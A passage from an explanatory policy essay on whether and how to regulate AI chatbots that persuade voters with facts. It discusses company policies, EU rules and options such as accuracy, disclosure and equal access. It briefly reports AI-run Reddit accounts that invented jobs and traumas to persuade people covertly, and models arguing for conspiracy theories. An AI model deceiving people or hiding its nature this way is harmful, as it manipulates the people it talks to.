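A search for manipulative cues would find few in the campaign bot's messages, because the bot mostly gives facts. But the efficacy measure would register the bot's full effect, since it counts any change of mind, whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues leave open when rational persuasion might itself cause harm, so their results don't show how much of that effect should count towards a threshold for manipulation.

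OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, treated persuasion as one of four risks to track and defined it broadly enough to include persuasion by facts. The company dropped the category in April 2025. The new version tracked only risks of severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy, among other criteria.

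OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how its models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. This is partly reasonable, since most of the persuasive effect in the expert comparison had faded within ten months. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds back.

In this case OpenAI's restriction on campaigning is stricter than any of the thresholds, because it applies even if every claim is true. Anthropic has moved closer to a rule based on methods. It used to bar campaign and lobbying content in general, but in August 2025 it narrowed the restriction to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. That wording might allow a campaign bot that waits for voters to contact it, but not one that texts a chosen list.

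Akbulut and colleagues also cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that mention harmful manipulation or related ideas, but say that standards for testing it are still at an early stage.

The table shows how small changes to the bot would alter its position under each rule.

| Rule | Position of the bot as described | A change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Very probably legal | It talks sick voters out of treatment |
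| High-risk list | High-risk from December 2027 | It argues about an issue with no vote coming |
| AI disclosure | Complies | It poses as a volunteer |
| Political advertising regulation | Probably covered, and legal if labelled | It uses voter data without consent |
| Code of Practice | The model's developer may need to assess it | It runs on a small open model |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Its effect would count, but the harm may be too small | It causes severe harm in a high-stakes setting |
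| OpenAI's campaigning restriction | Not allowed | It runs on another company's model |

### Should rules cover persuasion by facts?

Opponents of rules on informative persuasion can point to debunking, which relies on factual counterargument. Limiting how many claims a chatbot may make, or how far it may move opinion, would weaken debunking chatbots as well as campaign ones. It would also have governments decide how much true information people may hear from a source they have chosen to talk to. The Commission also accepts that advertising isn't inherently manipulative, though it is nearly always one-sided.

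The opposing view is that the harm depends on whether the claims are true, who has access to the technology and how many people it reaches. A rule about techniques can penalise an appeal to guilt that changes nobody's mind, while permitting a large volume of selected facts that changes thousands of minds. A rule about individual harm can also miss harm to society. Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society, which is one reason they study low-stakes effects.

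The disagreement depends largely on whether the other side can respond, and rivals and the press can't respond to what is said in a private chat. But few voters have talked to campaign bots so far, which weakens the case for acting quickly.

Free speech and the value of debunking are strong arguments against limits on volume or persuasive effect, because such limits would restrict honest and dishonest persuaders alike. They are much weaker arguments against requiring accuracy, because requiring GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories far more than its debunking.

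### Rules that don't depend on the technique

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but lawmakers wrote this rule partly for systems that sort job applications or assess loans, and it isn't clear what it means for political claims. Somebody would have to decide which claims are false. The election experiments found an accuracy gap between left and right, so the rule might affect one side more, and its enforcers would face accusations of bias. A milder rule could require vendors to publish their bots' error rates and correct reported mistakes. Neither rule would stop a bot from misleading people with true statements.

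**Disclosure.** The law could require a bot to disclose who runs it and what its purpose is, as well as that it is an AI. This probably wouldn't protect people much, since a warning didn't detectably weaken debunking. It may be more useful to make campaigns file their bots' instructions and a sample of anonymised transcripts, so that journalists and opponents can see what voters are being told.

**Limits on covert use.** The Reddit accounts that invented jobs and traumas would now break the EU's disclosure rule if they operated there, but the rule could be enforced only if somebody detected them. Hidden motives are harder to regulate. The European Commission has proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would ban steering shoppers by pressure, deception or hiding important information, according to Fakti.bg's *EC proposes ban on manipulation in online shopping*. The ban on hiding information might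 cover a shopping assistant that hides the drawbacks of sponsored products. But the proposal isn't law yet, and it concerns consumers, not voters.

An equal-access rule could require companies that sell a persuasive system to one campaign to offer it to rivals on the same terms. American broadcasters already have a similar duty when they sell airtime to candidates. The rule would not restrict what the systems claim, but it would make it harder for one side to buy an advantage. It would help less on questions such as the tram line, where a construction firm may have money for a bot and the residents may have no organisation to buy one.
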